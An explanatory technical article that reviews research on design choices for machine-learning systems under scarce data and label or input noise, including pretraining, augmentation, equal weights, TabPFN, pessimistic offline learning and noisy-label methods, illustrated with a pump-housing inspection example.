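Proofs can cover much more when a system has few inputs. The collision-warning networks take only five numbers, so a verifier can check a requirement across a whole region of flight situations, including ones absent from the training data. Another task in the competition requires proofs over every state of a control system with two to six variables. For such systems, a proof can partly make up for sparse data, as long as engineers can state what the system should do without relying on examples.

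The factory can't state what every acceptable photograph looks like, but it can describe some disturbances with one or two numbers. For example, it could try to prove that changing an image's brightness uniformly by up to 20% never makes the classifier accept any of the 40 known defective housings. If the proof succeeds, the factory could stop testing those images at brightness levels within that range and use the time to photograph housings through a dirty lens.

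## Which design choices hold up when data are scarce?

Pretraining has the best overall record when data are scarce, although it has failed on some realistic images. Altering the training images helps if the alterations resemble the changes the model will meet in use. With only a few dozen cases, a simple rule that weights every factor equally may beat one with fitted weights. A system that learns from old records usually does better if it avoids actions those records barely cover.

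### Nineteen methods on six datasets

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compares 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models. It describes each image by its attributes, using one as the label and another as a nuisance that should not affect the answer. In dSprites, for example, the classifier has to name a shape whatever its colour. The test images show every shape in every colour equally often, and the training images depart from this even mix in one of three ways.

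| Shift | Training images in dSprites | Best methods on average |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Each shape nearly always has its own colour | Learned augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Very few shapes are blue | Pretraining |
| Unseen data shift | No shapes are blue | Pretraining and standard augmentation |

The baseline was a network trained from scratch with rare groups oversampled. The pretrained version was a network trained on ImageNet, all of which was then fine-tuned. Standard augmentation randomly crops images and changes their colours. Learned augmentation uses a second network that can turn a blue heart into a red one without changing its shape. This method requires training images labelled by colour.

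Wiles and colleagues also shrank the whole training set while keeping the rare group at one image in 1,000. Pretraining and learned augmentation held up, but hand-designed augmentation performed poorly, even though designers often turn to it because they have few images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that alterations unlike the real variation waste a network's capacity, which may partly explain the poor result. Their test still differs considerably from the factory's problem, because at one in 1,000 a set of 300 images would usually contain no rare examples.

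In another test, they kept ten images of the rare group and corrupted a growing share of the labels. The methods' relative performance stayed fairly consistent. But the wrong labels were uniformly random, so the result doesn't show which method would work best when inspectors all mislabel the same cracks.

### Where pretraining did not help

Pretraining could greatly improve performance on the four datasets of simple objects, such as drawn shapes or toys, but it was much less reliable on the two realistic datasets, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Averages over all six therefore make pretraining look more reliable than it may be on a production line.

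Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the classifier must detect tumours in images from a hospital that was not in its training data. The best methods were augmentation and DANN, which trains a network so that its internal features don't reveal which hospital an image came from. iWildCam contains photographs of animals from cameras fixed in different places. The best models for new places were a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and a basic network with 3 million. These were the largest and smallest designs in the study, so size doesn't explain the result.

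Wiles and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps when it teaches a network to ignore changes that are also irrelevant to the new task. Pretraining on everyday photographs may teach it little about which differences between tissue samples to ignore. The effect of augmentation was also hard to predict. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simpler datasets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, even though tolerance of colour might seem useful there because hospitals stain their samples differently. Inverting the colours helped on two datasets and hurt on three.

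Performance also depended on what the methods had to predict. When the researchers asked for the colour of a dSprites image instead of its shape, every method handled unseen shapes almost perfectly. They conclude that knowing the dataset is not enough to choose the best method. A factory would have to compare methods on its own images.

### Has anything beaten standard training?

Wiles and colleagues contrast their gains with the results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). That study trained 45,900 networks to compare standard training with eight methods designed for new domains, such as a new artistic style or camera location. In one dataset, PACS, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. No method beat the average accuracy of standard training by more than one percentage point, regardless of how the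 researchers chose its settings.

When settings were chosen using held-back images from the training domains, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best alternative averaged 67.2%. A version of distributionally robust optimisation that gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors averaged 65.5%, so focusing on the hardest training domains did not improve accuracy on a different domain.

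The two studies conflict less than they appear to. On five of their seven datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a standard training baseline that already included ImageNet pretraining and data augmentation. Wiles and colleagues started from a plainer baseline and tested pretraining and augmentation as methods, so gains from pretraining appear as improvements in their results but are already part of the baseline in the other study. Wiles and colleagues also found that methods designed for new domains were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

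Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a large gain from invariant risk minimisation on one dataset, Colored MNIST, when they chose the settings using images from the test domain, but not when they used only the training domains. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label to a different degree in each domain. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain. It reached 70.2%, against 58.5% for standard training, when they used test-domain images to choose the settings. The figures were 51.8% and 52.0% when they used only the training domains.

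A designer who has labelled images from the new domain could usually just train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly note that the easiest practical solution for cartoons would be to collect and label a few. For the pump factory, photographing some housings under glare may help more than a special training method.

### What pretraining can fix

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer an explanation for some of these mixed results. Pretraining can help a model with inputs unlike its training data, but it generally doesn't correct a bias within those data. They prove this for logistic regression, where training from any starting point ends at

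final weights = weights fixed by the training data + starting weights in directions the training data never vary

Suppose a classifier scores a housing by adding w₁ times the contrast along a crack to w₂ times the amount of glare, and rejects the housing if the total is positive. If no training image contains glare, changing w₂ doesn't affect the training loss, so training leaves w₂ at its starting value. Say training sets w₁ to 2, and a cracked housing has a contrast of 1 and a glare of 2. If w₂ started at a random value of −1.5, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier accepts the cracked housing. If w₂ started at −0.1 because of pretraining on varied photographs, the score is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the classifier rejects it.

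Pretraining has no such effect on w₁, because the training images do vary in contrast. If the inspectors' labels train the classifier to ignore hairline cracks, it will ignore them from any starting point. The theorem assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum, so a deep network whose training stops early may keep more of what it learned in pretraining.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested real networks. They measured how far a model's accuracy on changed images exceeded the level predicted from its accuracy on ordinary ones. Pretrained models did much better than predicted when the changed images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down, but almost no better when a familiar tint had become misleading or the classes had changed in frequency. Of 55 pretrained models tested on a new set of photographs much like the training set, the best exceeded its predicted accuracy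 by only 1.8 points.

Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining consistently helped with spurious correlations, which seems to contradict this result, but they measured the whole gain in accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted only the gain beyond what they would expect from a generally more accurate model. A pretrained model can make fewer mistakes overall and still rely on a misleading colour. The Camelyon17 result is harder to explain, since an unseen hospital is the kind of novelty that pretraining should help with. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their finding a rule of thumb, and this looks like an exception.

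If pretraining already helps a model tolerate unfamiliar conditions, the designer's own examples can be few and uniform, provided they are free of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognise hair colour from 64 carefully chosen examples, and it was more robust than one trained on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The factory could try the same with a few dozen housings that someone has cut open to check for cracks. It may need more than 64, because a hairline crack is much harder to see than hair colour.

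### Tests with newer models

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 26 methods, eight datasets and over 100,000 models. They also combined shifts, for example pairing a rare group with a misleading correlation. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, although when one shift was severe, it tended to determine the overall difficulty. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others.

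In the newer study, hand-designed augmentation did best overall on both synthetic and realistic data. This supports Wiles and colleagues' advice to try it first, but it doesn't address their warning about small datasets, because none of the seven kinds of shift tested involved shrinking the whole training set.

Jeon and colleagues also tested CLIP, GPT-4o and other models that can classify images from a written description, without training them on the task. These models did well on simple datasets but much worse on complex, realistic ones. Wiles and colleagues found a similar pattern for ImageNet pretraining. The models Jeon and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

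On PACS, better pretraining has raised accuracy far more than special training methods have. All the results in the table come from standard training. The first row is from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and the others are from *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), which trained linear classifiers on the features of larger pretrained models.

| Pretrained model | Average accuracy across the four styles |
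|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 85.7% |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.0% |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 98.6% |

The same paper's method, which gives the classifier information about each image's style, improved most of the results but added little for the largest models. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) reports a similarly modest gain across three benchmarks, from 77.0% with standard fine-tuning of CLIP to 78.1% with its method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's main finding has therefore held up well, even though the baseline is now much stronger.

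High scores on PACS may exaggerate how well these models handle new conditions. Their pretraining data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so these styles are new only to the last stage of training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) makes this criticism and cites evidence that CLIP does worse on unfamiliar domains after retraining on cleaner data. The shallow pits left by a particular mould are much less likely than cartoons to appear in pretraining data.

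### When equal weights are enough

With very few data, a designer may do better by not fitting some quantities. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). To predict a student's grades, for example, he would put test scores and other predictors on a common scale, reverse any whose higher values went with lower grades, and add them with equal weights. Such sums often predicted new cases nearly as well as sums with weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better.

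Suppose the factory predicts a casting's strength from five independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their true weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the unexplained part of the strength has a variance of 1. If the measurements are normally distributed and the factory has n past castings, the average squared error in excess of the lowest achievable is

fitted weights: 5 / (n − 6)

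equal weights: 0.10 + 1.1 / (n − 2)

The 0.10 is the sum of the squared differences between the true weights and their average of 0.3. This error comes from treating the weights as equal, and more data would not reduce it. The remaining term is small because the factory estimates only one number, the common weight.

| Past castings | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
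| 46 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 0.104 |

Equal weights have lower error than fitted weights when there are fewer than 46 castings, even though the largest true weight is five times the smallest. With 300 castings, the excess error of equal weights is six times that of fitted weights. Equal weighting acts like extreme shrinkage, but has no strength parameter to tune.

To use Dawes's rule, someone must know whether a higher value of each measurement should raise or lower the prediction. An engineer can say that more porosity means a weaker casting, but nobody can say whether pixel 80,000 of a photograph should be bright or dark. Equal weights therefore suit problems with a few meaningful measurements and can't replace an image classifier.

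Investors face a similar choice between optimising a portfolio and splitting their money equally. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 optimising methods with an equal split on seven sets of financial data, and none was consistently better than the equal split. Using figures typical of US shares, they estimated that standard optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform an equal split of 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 assets.

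Optimisation needs so much data because monthly returns vary far more than average returns differ between assets, which makes the optimiser's curse severe. Where the options differ clearly, as in the casting example, fitted weights outperform equal weights with much less data. The amount of data needed depends on how much the true weights differ and how noisy the data are, so 3,000 months is not a general threshold.

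### A prior learned from synthetic tables

For small datasets, TabPFN uses a large pretrained network instead of a simple rule. It makes predictions from tables, such as a list of castings with their temperatures, alloys and test results. Its developers trained it on a great many synthetic tables. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known answers to predict the missing ones, without changing its weights.

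As a simpler example of such training, suppose a program generates millions of factories, each with a defect rate chosen evenly between 0% and 100%. A network receives the results for n housings from one factory, k of them defective, and is trained to predict the chance that the next one is defective. The most accurate answer is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so a well-trained network gives roughly that. After five good housings it predicts about 14% rather than 0%, because it has learned from the simulated factories that five good results are weak evidence.

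Training on invented factories also builds in the assumption that real ones are similar. If real factories have defect rates near 1%, a prediction of 14% is far too high. After 300 housings, three of them defective, the prediction is 4/302, or 1.3%, and the invented factories barely affect it. A learned prior therefore has the most influence when data are scarcest, whether it is right or wrong. Training on invented factories resembles domain randomisation in robotics.

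Noah Hollmann and colleagues tested the 2025 version of TabPFN against standard methods. With half the rows of each table, it did as well as the next best method with all of them. To test outliers, they multiplied a random 2% of cells by random factors, which had little effect on TabPFN. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper by other researchers, reports the developers' claim that the model beats all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It agrees that the approach could become a powerful alternative to conventional statistics but considers the model imperfect.

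The best model overall may not be the best on a particular table. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes an evaluation on more than 300 datasets in which this version had about a 25% chance of being the most accurate method. That is a strong result against many competitors, but another method did better on most tables. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) argues that researchers should ask which pretrained version suits which kind of problem, instead of calling one model the best for all tables.

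In that paper, TabPFN also has a practical advantage because it needs no training on a new table and so avoids much of the search for good settings. A conventional network may do well on a small table with the right settings, but finding them requires data to test on and leads to overestimates of its performance. When rows are few, performance on the default settings therefore matters more than the best achievable performance.

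TabPFN's main limit is table size. *TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) is one of several attempts to extend the model beyond small tables with few columns. TabICL, a related model, can handle up to 500,000 rows. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) argues that robustness involves more than accuracy, and that industrial users need to know whether a model's internal signals still favour informative columns when a table contains noise.

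### Learning decisions from old records

A factory may also want to learn how to act from records of what its staff did. Suppose it has logged an inspection score for each shift under three lighting settings, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 between shifts.

| Light | Shifts logged | Average score | Standard error | Average minus two standard errors | Average plus two standard errors |
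|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 80 | 0.5 | 79 | 81 |
| Medium | 25 | 82 | 2 | 78 | 86 |
| High | 4 | 84 | 5 | 74 | 94 |

A greedy rule picks high light because it has the highest average, though that average comes from only four shifts. A pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, here two standard errors, from each average and picks low light. If the factory could experiment, more results would correct an average that was high by luck, but a fixed log provides no new results.

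The case for the penalty takes one line of algebra. Suppose every setting's true value lies within its penalty b of its average. The chosen setting's true value is at least its average minus its penalty, and the pessimistic rule chose it because that figure was the highest. It is therefore at least the best setting's average minus that setting's own penalty, which gives

loss from choosing wrongly ≤ 2 × b for the best setting

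If low light is the best setting, the pessimistic rule loses at most 2 points. The greedy rule loses at most the sum of the penalties for the best setting and the one it chose, which is 11 points if it chose high light. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic method needs good records of only one good way of acting, while a greedy method needs good records of every way it might choose. But if high light is the best setting, the limit on the pessimistic rule's loss is 20 points, because the log contains so little evidence in favour of high light.

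Errors can grow when one decision leads to another. Suppose an action in the log earned 1 point and led to a situation where the staff always did something worth 2 points. Suppose also that the learning program starts with an arbitrary estimate of 50 points for an action nobody tried there. If the program calculates the first action's value using the highest estimate for the next action, it gets 51 instead of 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the failure to choosing the highest estimate, which can select an untried action merely because its starting estimate was high.

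Pessimistic value iteration, which Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang introduced, applies the penalty at every step:

value of an action = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − penalty for poor coverage

A penalty of 48 or more on the untried action would restore the correct value of 3. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the system will also avoid excellent actions that the data cover poorly.

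### Is caution the best policy?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenged the idea that theory singles out pessimism. They studied rules that choose the option with the highest value of

average + α / √(number of times logged)

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, greedy when α is zero, and optimistic when α is positive, because a positive α favours options with few records. For any α within a suitable range, these rules provably have nearly the same worst-case loss, roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records for the least-tried option. No other method can do much better in the worst case.

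Worst-case performance doesn't distinguish the rules because it depends on the option with the fewest records. If the log has only four shifts under high light, no formula can establish whether high light is better or worse than low light. Any rule can therefore lose, either by avoiding high light when it is better or by choosing it when it is worse.

The rules differ in particular situations. Pessimism does well if the log contains many records of at least one good option, while optimism does well if the log covers all the bad options thoroughly, so that any option with few records is good. This could happen if a safety restriction had kept staff from using the best setting. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is close to the best in every situation. Any rule that does well in one situation will, in some other situation, have a loss arbitrarily many times that of the best rule there.

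They nevertheless give a reason to prefer pessimism when there are many options. Suppose chance decides which m of k options have plentiful records. The guarantee for pessimism is then better than the guarantee for optimism with probability at least

1 − m! (k − m)! / k!

With two options and one well covered, this probability is 50%. With ten options and five well covered, it is 99.6%, because only one of the 252 possible selections covers exactly the five worst options. The calculation compares guarantees rather than actual losses, but in simulations, too, pessimism became the best rule in nearly every case as the number of options grew. Real logs don't cover options at random, and when staff mostly repeat what works, that strengthens the case for pessimism.

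Xiao and colleagues also found a standard by which pessimism is nearly the best rule and the others can be arbitrarily worse. It measures each rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value from the log. Large losses therefore count for less when the best option has few records, which is where pessimism does badly. The result shows when pessimism works more than it shows that designers should adopt it.

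These results concern average losses, which are an inadequate measure when a single mistake could do serious harm. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) defends pessimism for medical treatments and self-driving cars, where an untested action could injure someone. However, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites evidence that a sufficiently broad and varied log may reduce the need for a penalty.

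A lighting setting is unlikely to injure anyone, so the factory could try high light for another 21 shifts while people double-check the housings. That would reduce the standard error from 5 to 2. If the average stayed at 84, the pessimistic estimate would rise from 74 to 80, and the factory would then choose high light even under the cautious rule.

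## Which design choices hold up under noise?

No single method works for every kind of noise. Methods that discard suspicious labels work well on balanced datasets but can erase rare classes, and stopping training early sometimes works better. Corrupting the inputs during training protects a model against changes that damage the same features, but can leave it more vulnerable to others. For language models tuned on human preferences, the known remedies reduce harm from random errors much more than harm from biases people share.

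### Four ways to handle wrong labels

A large network can eventually memorise every wrong label in its training set. Most methods for preventing this belong to one of four families.

Robust losses limit how strongly one example can influence training. If the model gives a label probability p, the standard penalty is −ln p, which has no upper limit, so training pushes hard towards a label the model considers almost impossible. The penalty 1 − p never exceeds 1 and pushes very little in such cases. With two classes and 20% of labels flipped at random, its average is

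0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.2 + 0.6(1 − p)

where p is now the probability the model gives to the correct label. Whatever minimises this penalty on the noisy labels therefore also minimises it on the correct ones. The drawback is that the model also learns slowly from correct labels it finds surprising. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) compromises by adding a penalty of this kind to the standard one.

Another family of methods estimates how often each class is mislabeled as another. Suppose inspectors label 30% of defective housings good and 10% of good ones defective. If the model thinks a housing is 90% likely to be defective, the chance that it was labeled defective is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 64%. Training compares this 64% with the actual label, so the model can account for some "good" labels without becoming less sure that the housing is defective. This works if the error rates depend only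 on the true class, but not if the inspectors make most of their mistakes on hairline cracks.

Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, and selection methods rely on this. Early in training, examples with wrong labels usually have high losses, so these methods train only on examples with small losses. Co-Teaching trains two networks at once, and each selects small-loss examples for the other. Co-Teaching needs an estimate of the share of wrong labels to decide how many examples to drop.

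The last family keeps all the examples but limits memorisation. Early-learning regularisation (ELR) penalises the network for moving away from the predictions it made earlier in training. CDR identifies the parameters that matter most for fitting correct labels and restrains the others.

### A test on skin images

Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, compared eight methods in a set-up that would suit a factory with little computing power. They passed each image through a large, unchanged pretrained network and trained only a small classifier on its output. Their main dataset has 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic classes, the largest 54 times the size of the smallest.

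They corrupted up to 40% of the labels in two ways. Random errors replaced a label with any other class, while patterned errors replaced it with a similar-looking class, such as labeling a melanoma as an ordinary mole. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Correct labels | 40% random errors | 40% patterned errors |
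|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Label smoothing | 69.3% | 46.3% | 55.1% |
| ELR | 63.4% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CUFIT | 66.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Co-Teaching | 63.2% | 50.5% | 35.1% |

Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in each label. CUFIT, which here means Li and Wang's adaptation of an earlier method, trains a simple linear classifier on all the images and keeps only those whose labels match its predictions. A small network learns from these images and filters them again for a final network. The second filter added only 0.2 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, so one filter would have worked nearly as well.

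ELR was clearly better than CUFIT under random errors and clearly worse under patterned ones, with five runs of each. A designer who doesn't know which kind of error is present can't rely on either ranking. Protection also lowered performance when the labels were correct, by about 5 points for ELR and Co-Teaching. Label smoothing caused no such drop, and it matched or beat CUFIT at patterned error rates of 10% to 30%.

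Plain training did worse under random errors than under patterned ones, although random errors should be easier to average out. This is probably because some classes are rare. Only 239 of the images show dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. If 40% of all labels changed at random, about 143 of these images would keep the right label, but about 1,430 images of other conditions would be mislabeled as dermatofibroma. Random errors that are harmless in a balanced dataset can therefore outnumber the correct labels in a rare class.

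### Why rare classes disappear

Co-Teaching still had an overall accuracy of 68% under patterned errors, even though it correctly classified none of the test images in three of the eight classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer that needs treatment.

This happens because the program ranks all the examples together by loss. Suppose that early in training the model gives the correct label of a rare defect a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.3, and the wrong label of a common housing a probability of 20%, for a loss of 1.6. The program keeps the wrong label and drops the correct one. The next round of training has fewer examples of the rare defect, so their losses rise further and the program drops more of them.

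Li and Wang attribute the general weakness of loss-based selection to overlap between the losses of correct and incorrect labels. They measured overlaps of 53% to 61% and contrast these with 20% to 30% in set-ups that also adjust the pretrained network. However, overlap alone can't explain why Co-Teaching collapsed with 40% patterned errors but not with 40% random errors, because the overlap was almost the same in both cases (61.0% and 60.7%).

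Their comparison of selection rules supports the same conclusion. When both rules kept about 40% of the images under patterned errors, 82.2% of the labels chosen by loss were correct, compared with 79.2% of those chosen by agreement with a prediction, though a rule that chooses mostly correct labels can still leave out a whole class. When the loss rule kept about 60% of the images, only 68.4% of their labels were correct, little better than the 60% expected from choosing at random.

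On a more balanced set of blood-cell images with the same patterned errors, Co-Teaching reached 94.1%, compared with 82.3% for plain training and 96.3% for ELR, the best method there. On the skin images, Co-Teaching collapsed with all three pretrained networks, so the imbalance seems to matter more than the choice of network. The factory has 260 good images and 40 defective ones. If only five of the defective ones show hairline cracks, a loss-based filter could easily remove all five.

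### Mistakes made by real annotators

The same failure can also occur when the whole network is trained, so it does not require keeping the pretrained network fixed. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on seven medical datasets. On one set of skin images, with 20% of labels wrong and the errors concentrated on confusing images, Co-Teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training and never recognised either class.

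In both benchmarks, the best method also changes with the noise. In the test by Ma and colleagues, Co-Teaching's overall accuracy was 7 points below that of plain training at 20% errors but 10 points above it at 50%. Even at 50%, Co-Teaching did worse than plain training on most individual classes.

Three of the datasets contain real labelling errors. The smallest has 1,600 training images of retinas, labelled by community health workers and checked by experts. In the table, every row except the second shows accuracy averaged over the last five rounds of training. The second row shows the accuracy of plain training stopped at the round that scored best on a separate set of images with noisy labels.

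| Method | Retinas, small set | Retinas, large set | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| Plain training, stopped early | 59.4% | 67.2% | 34.3% |
| SCE | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| CDR | 50.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| Co-Teaching | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DISC | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| DISC, modified | 57.2% | 68.5% | 40.7% |

DISC selects labels by the model's confidence and corrects some of those it rejects. Ma and colleagues added a robust loss, label smoothing and a separate confidence threshold for each class, so that rare classes were no longer held to the same threshold as common ones. These changes raised DISC's accuracy by 9 to 14 points. SCE and CDR, which keep every example, beat plain training on all three datasets, though some gains were under a point.

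Early stopping did better on the small retina set than any of the specialised methods. In another test, with half the labels of a tissue dataset randomly wrong, plain training ended at 52% accuracy but reached 93% when stopped early. Unlike Co-Teaching, early stopping doesn't require the designer to know the error rate. But it lowered accuracy on the X-rays, and it needs a validation set whose errors aren't systematic. If the same inspectors label that set, it will favour a classifier that repeats their mistake about cracks.

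### Fewer examples make noise harder to find

Filtering discards many correct labels along with the wrong ones. With 40% random errors, CUFIT's first filter kept 39% of the skin images, including only 53% of those with correct labels. At the same rates, a factory with 300 images, 180 of them correctly labeled, would train on 117 images, 96 of them correctly labeled. The share of wrong labels would fall from 40% to 18%, but the factory would lose almost half of its correctly labeled images.

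Peng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Radial-Angular Geometry for Reliable Update Diagnosis in Noisy-Label Learning*, tried to avoid discarding correct labels that are hard to learn. These labels and wrong ones can both produce a high loss, so the researchers examined the change each label would make to the model. They compared the direction of that change with the direction given by a reference model, a running average of the model's earlier versions.

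Suppose the model gives a housing a 60% probability of being good, but the housing is labelled "defective". Training on the label would push the model towards "defective". If the reference model gives a probability of 80%, it pushes the model towards "good", so the method gives the label less weight. If the reference model gives 30%, it also pushes towards "defective", so the method relies on the label despite its high loss.

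They tested this on CIFAR-10 with smaller and smaller shares of the training images. The full-data scores match their results for 20% random errors. Each cell below gives test accuracy, then the share of hard labels that the method wrongly flagged, where hard labels are the fifth of correct labels with the highest losses.

| Training images | IDO, an earlier method | Size of change only | Size and direction |
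|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 90.4%, 25% | 91.5%, 22% | 93.5%, 16% |
| 25,000 | 85.4%, 38% | 89.2%, 34% | 90.8%, 28% |
| 10,000 | 79.0%, 51% | 84.7%, 46% | 84.3%, 49% |

With 10,000 images, all three methods wrongly flagged about half of the hard correct labels. The most sophisticated method lost its lead because the reference model depends on the same smaller dataset and becomes less stable. The 0.4-point difference in the last row is too small to rely on without error bars. The comparison leaves out plain training, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen just from having fewer images.

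Even 10,000 images is far more than the factory's 300. An inspector could recheck all 300 labels by hand in a day or two, and a second check by someone with a better test for cracks would probably help more than any of these methods.

### Which tasks tolerate corrupted data

The harm from noise also depends on what the model produces. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) added random errors to the training data of language models, image classifiers and image generators. They also increased the amount of training so that each model still saw the same number of correct examples. A factory that mislabels its data loses correct examples too, so its results would probably be worse.

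When half the training data were wrong, the results were:

| Task | Measure | Without errors | With 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text (GPT-2) | Average loss per token, lower is better | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Classifying 10 kinds of object | Accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| Classifying 100 kinds of object | Accuracy | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| Generating 10 kinds of object | Images that match the requested kind | 94.1% | 40.6% |
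| Generating 100 kinds of object | Images that match the requested kind | 65.2% | 17.0% |

Peng and Jin attribute the differences to how much information the model receives. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) from a long passage, while an image generator produces a whole picture from a single label. They support this with two more text tasks, using errors from a half-trained model. Loss rose by 17.9% for summarising long articles and by 31.5% for translating much shorter passages. But summarising and translating differ in other ways, so the length of the input may not be the cause.

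Much of the table has a simpler explanation. A classifier outputs only the most likely class, which random errors leave unchanged, but a generator reproduces the proportions in its training data. If half the images labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that learned the data perfectly would draw a cat only half the time when given that label. Multiplying 50% by the original 94.1% gives 47%, not far above the observed 40.6%. With 100 kinds of object, the same calculation gives 33%, so the errors did considerable further damage there.

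The language model's result fits this explanation. A model that learned the corrupted text perfectly would give half its probability to random tokens, which would halve the probability of the right token and add ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The measured increase was 0.72. The model's ranking of plausible tokens had probably changed very little, but anyone who needed accurate probabilities would have to correct the model's output.

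Classifiers trained on larger datasets were more robust to errors. With 50% errors, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 50.8% on ten classes from ImageNet but rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%, on the full set of 1.28 million images. Peng and Jin attribute the rise to the extra training. They also found that random errors cancel because the model updates computed from corrupted examples point in unrelated directions. Those updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.001, compared with 0.52 for updates from correct examples (1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). Averaging over a larger batch therefore strengthens the signal relative to the noise. Systematic errors don't cancel, and the classifier's accuracy collapsed when Peng and Jin mislabelled images systematically.

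### Training on corrupted inputs

A trained model may also have to work with dirty lenses and vibrating sensors. The usual defence is to corrupt the training inputs in a similar way while leaving the labels unchanged. The program can apply different corruption each time it uses an image, so 300 photographs can yield any number of dusty versions.

In the simplest case, this amounts to shrinkage. Suppose a model predicts y as wx, and training adds noise with mean zero and variance τ² to x. The average squared error becomes

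(y − wx)² + τ²w²

because the noise is as likely to raise the prediction as to lower it. The added term penalises large weights, so the model relies less on the noisy input. If it has another source of information, it relies more on that.

Suppose the factory uses an ultrasonic probe alongside its camera. Each sensor reads 1 for a good housing and −1 for a defective one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the housings are defective, and a linear classifier adds the two readings with fixed weights. Dust raises the standard deviation of the camera's noise to 2, vibration does the same to the probe's, and glare lowers the camera's reading by 2. Training on clean data gives the sensors equal weight, while training on dusty data gives the probe 16 times the camera's weight.

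| Condition in use | Error after clean training | Error after dusty training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Dust | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Glare | 25.0% | 2.0% |
| Vibration | 16.6% | 29.8% |

Training with dust also protects against glare, even though dust is random and glare is systematic, because both affect the camera. But it makes vibration nearly twice as harmful, because the classifier now depends on the probe, which vibration disturbs. Whether protection carries over depends on which features a disturbance damages, and these may differ even between disturbances that look alike.

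Training an image classifier on distorted images can make it more robust to some distortions and less robust to others. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of distortion could outperform people on it but did very poorly on others. Training on images with scattered black and white pixels didn't even protect against another kind of pixel noise. In 2019, Dong Yin and colleagues reported that training with random pixel noise, or adversarial training, improved robustness to distortions of fine detail but reduced robustness to fog and changes in contrast, which alter broad patterns of light and dark.

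Such conflicts are not inevitable. In the large 2025 comparison by Jeon and colleagues described earlier, methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others. But that study covered shifts such as rare groups and misleading correlations, so its findings may not hold for dust and vibration.

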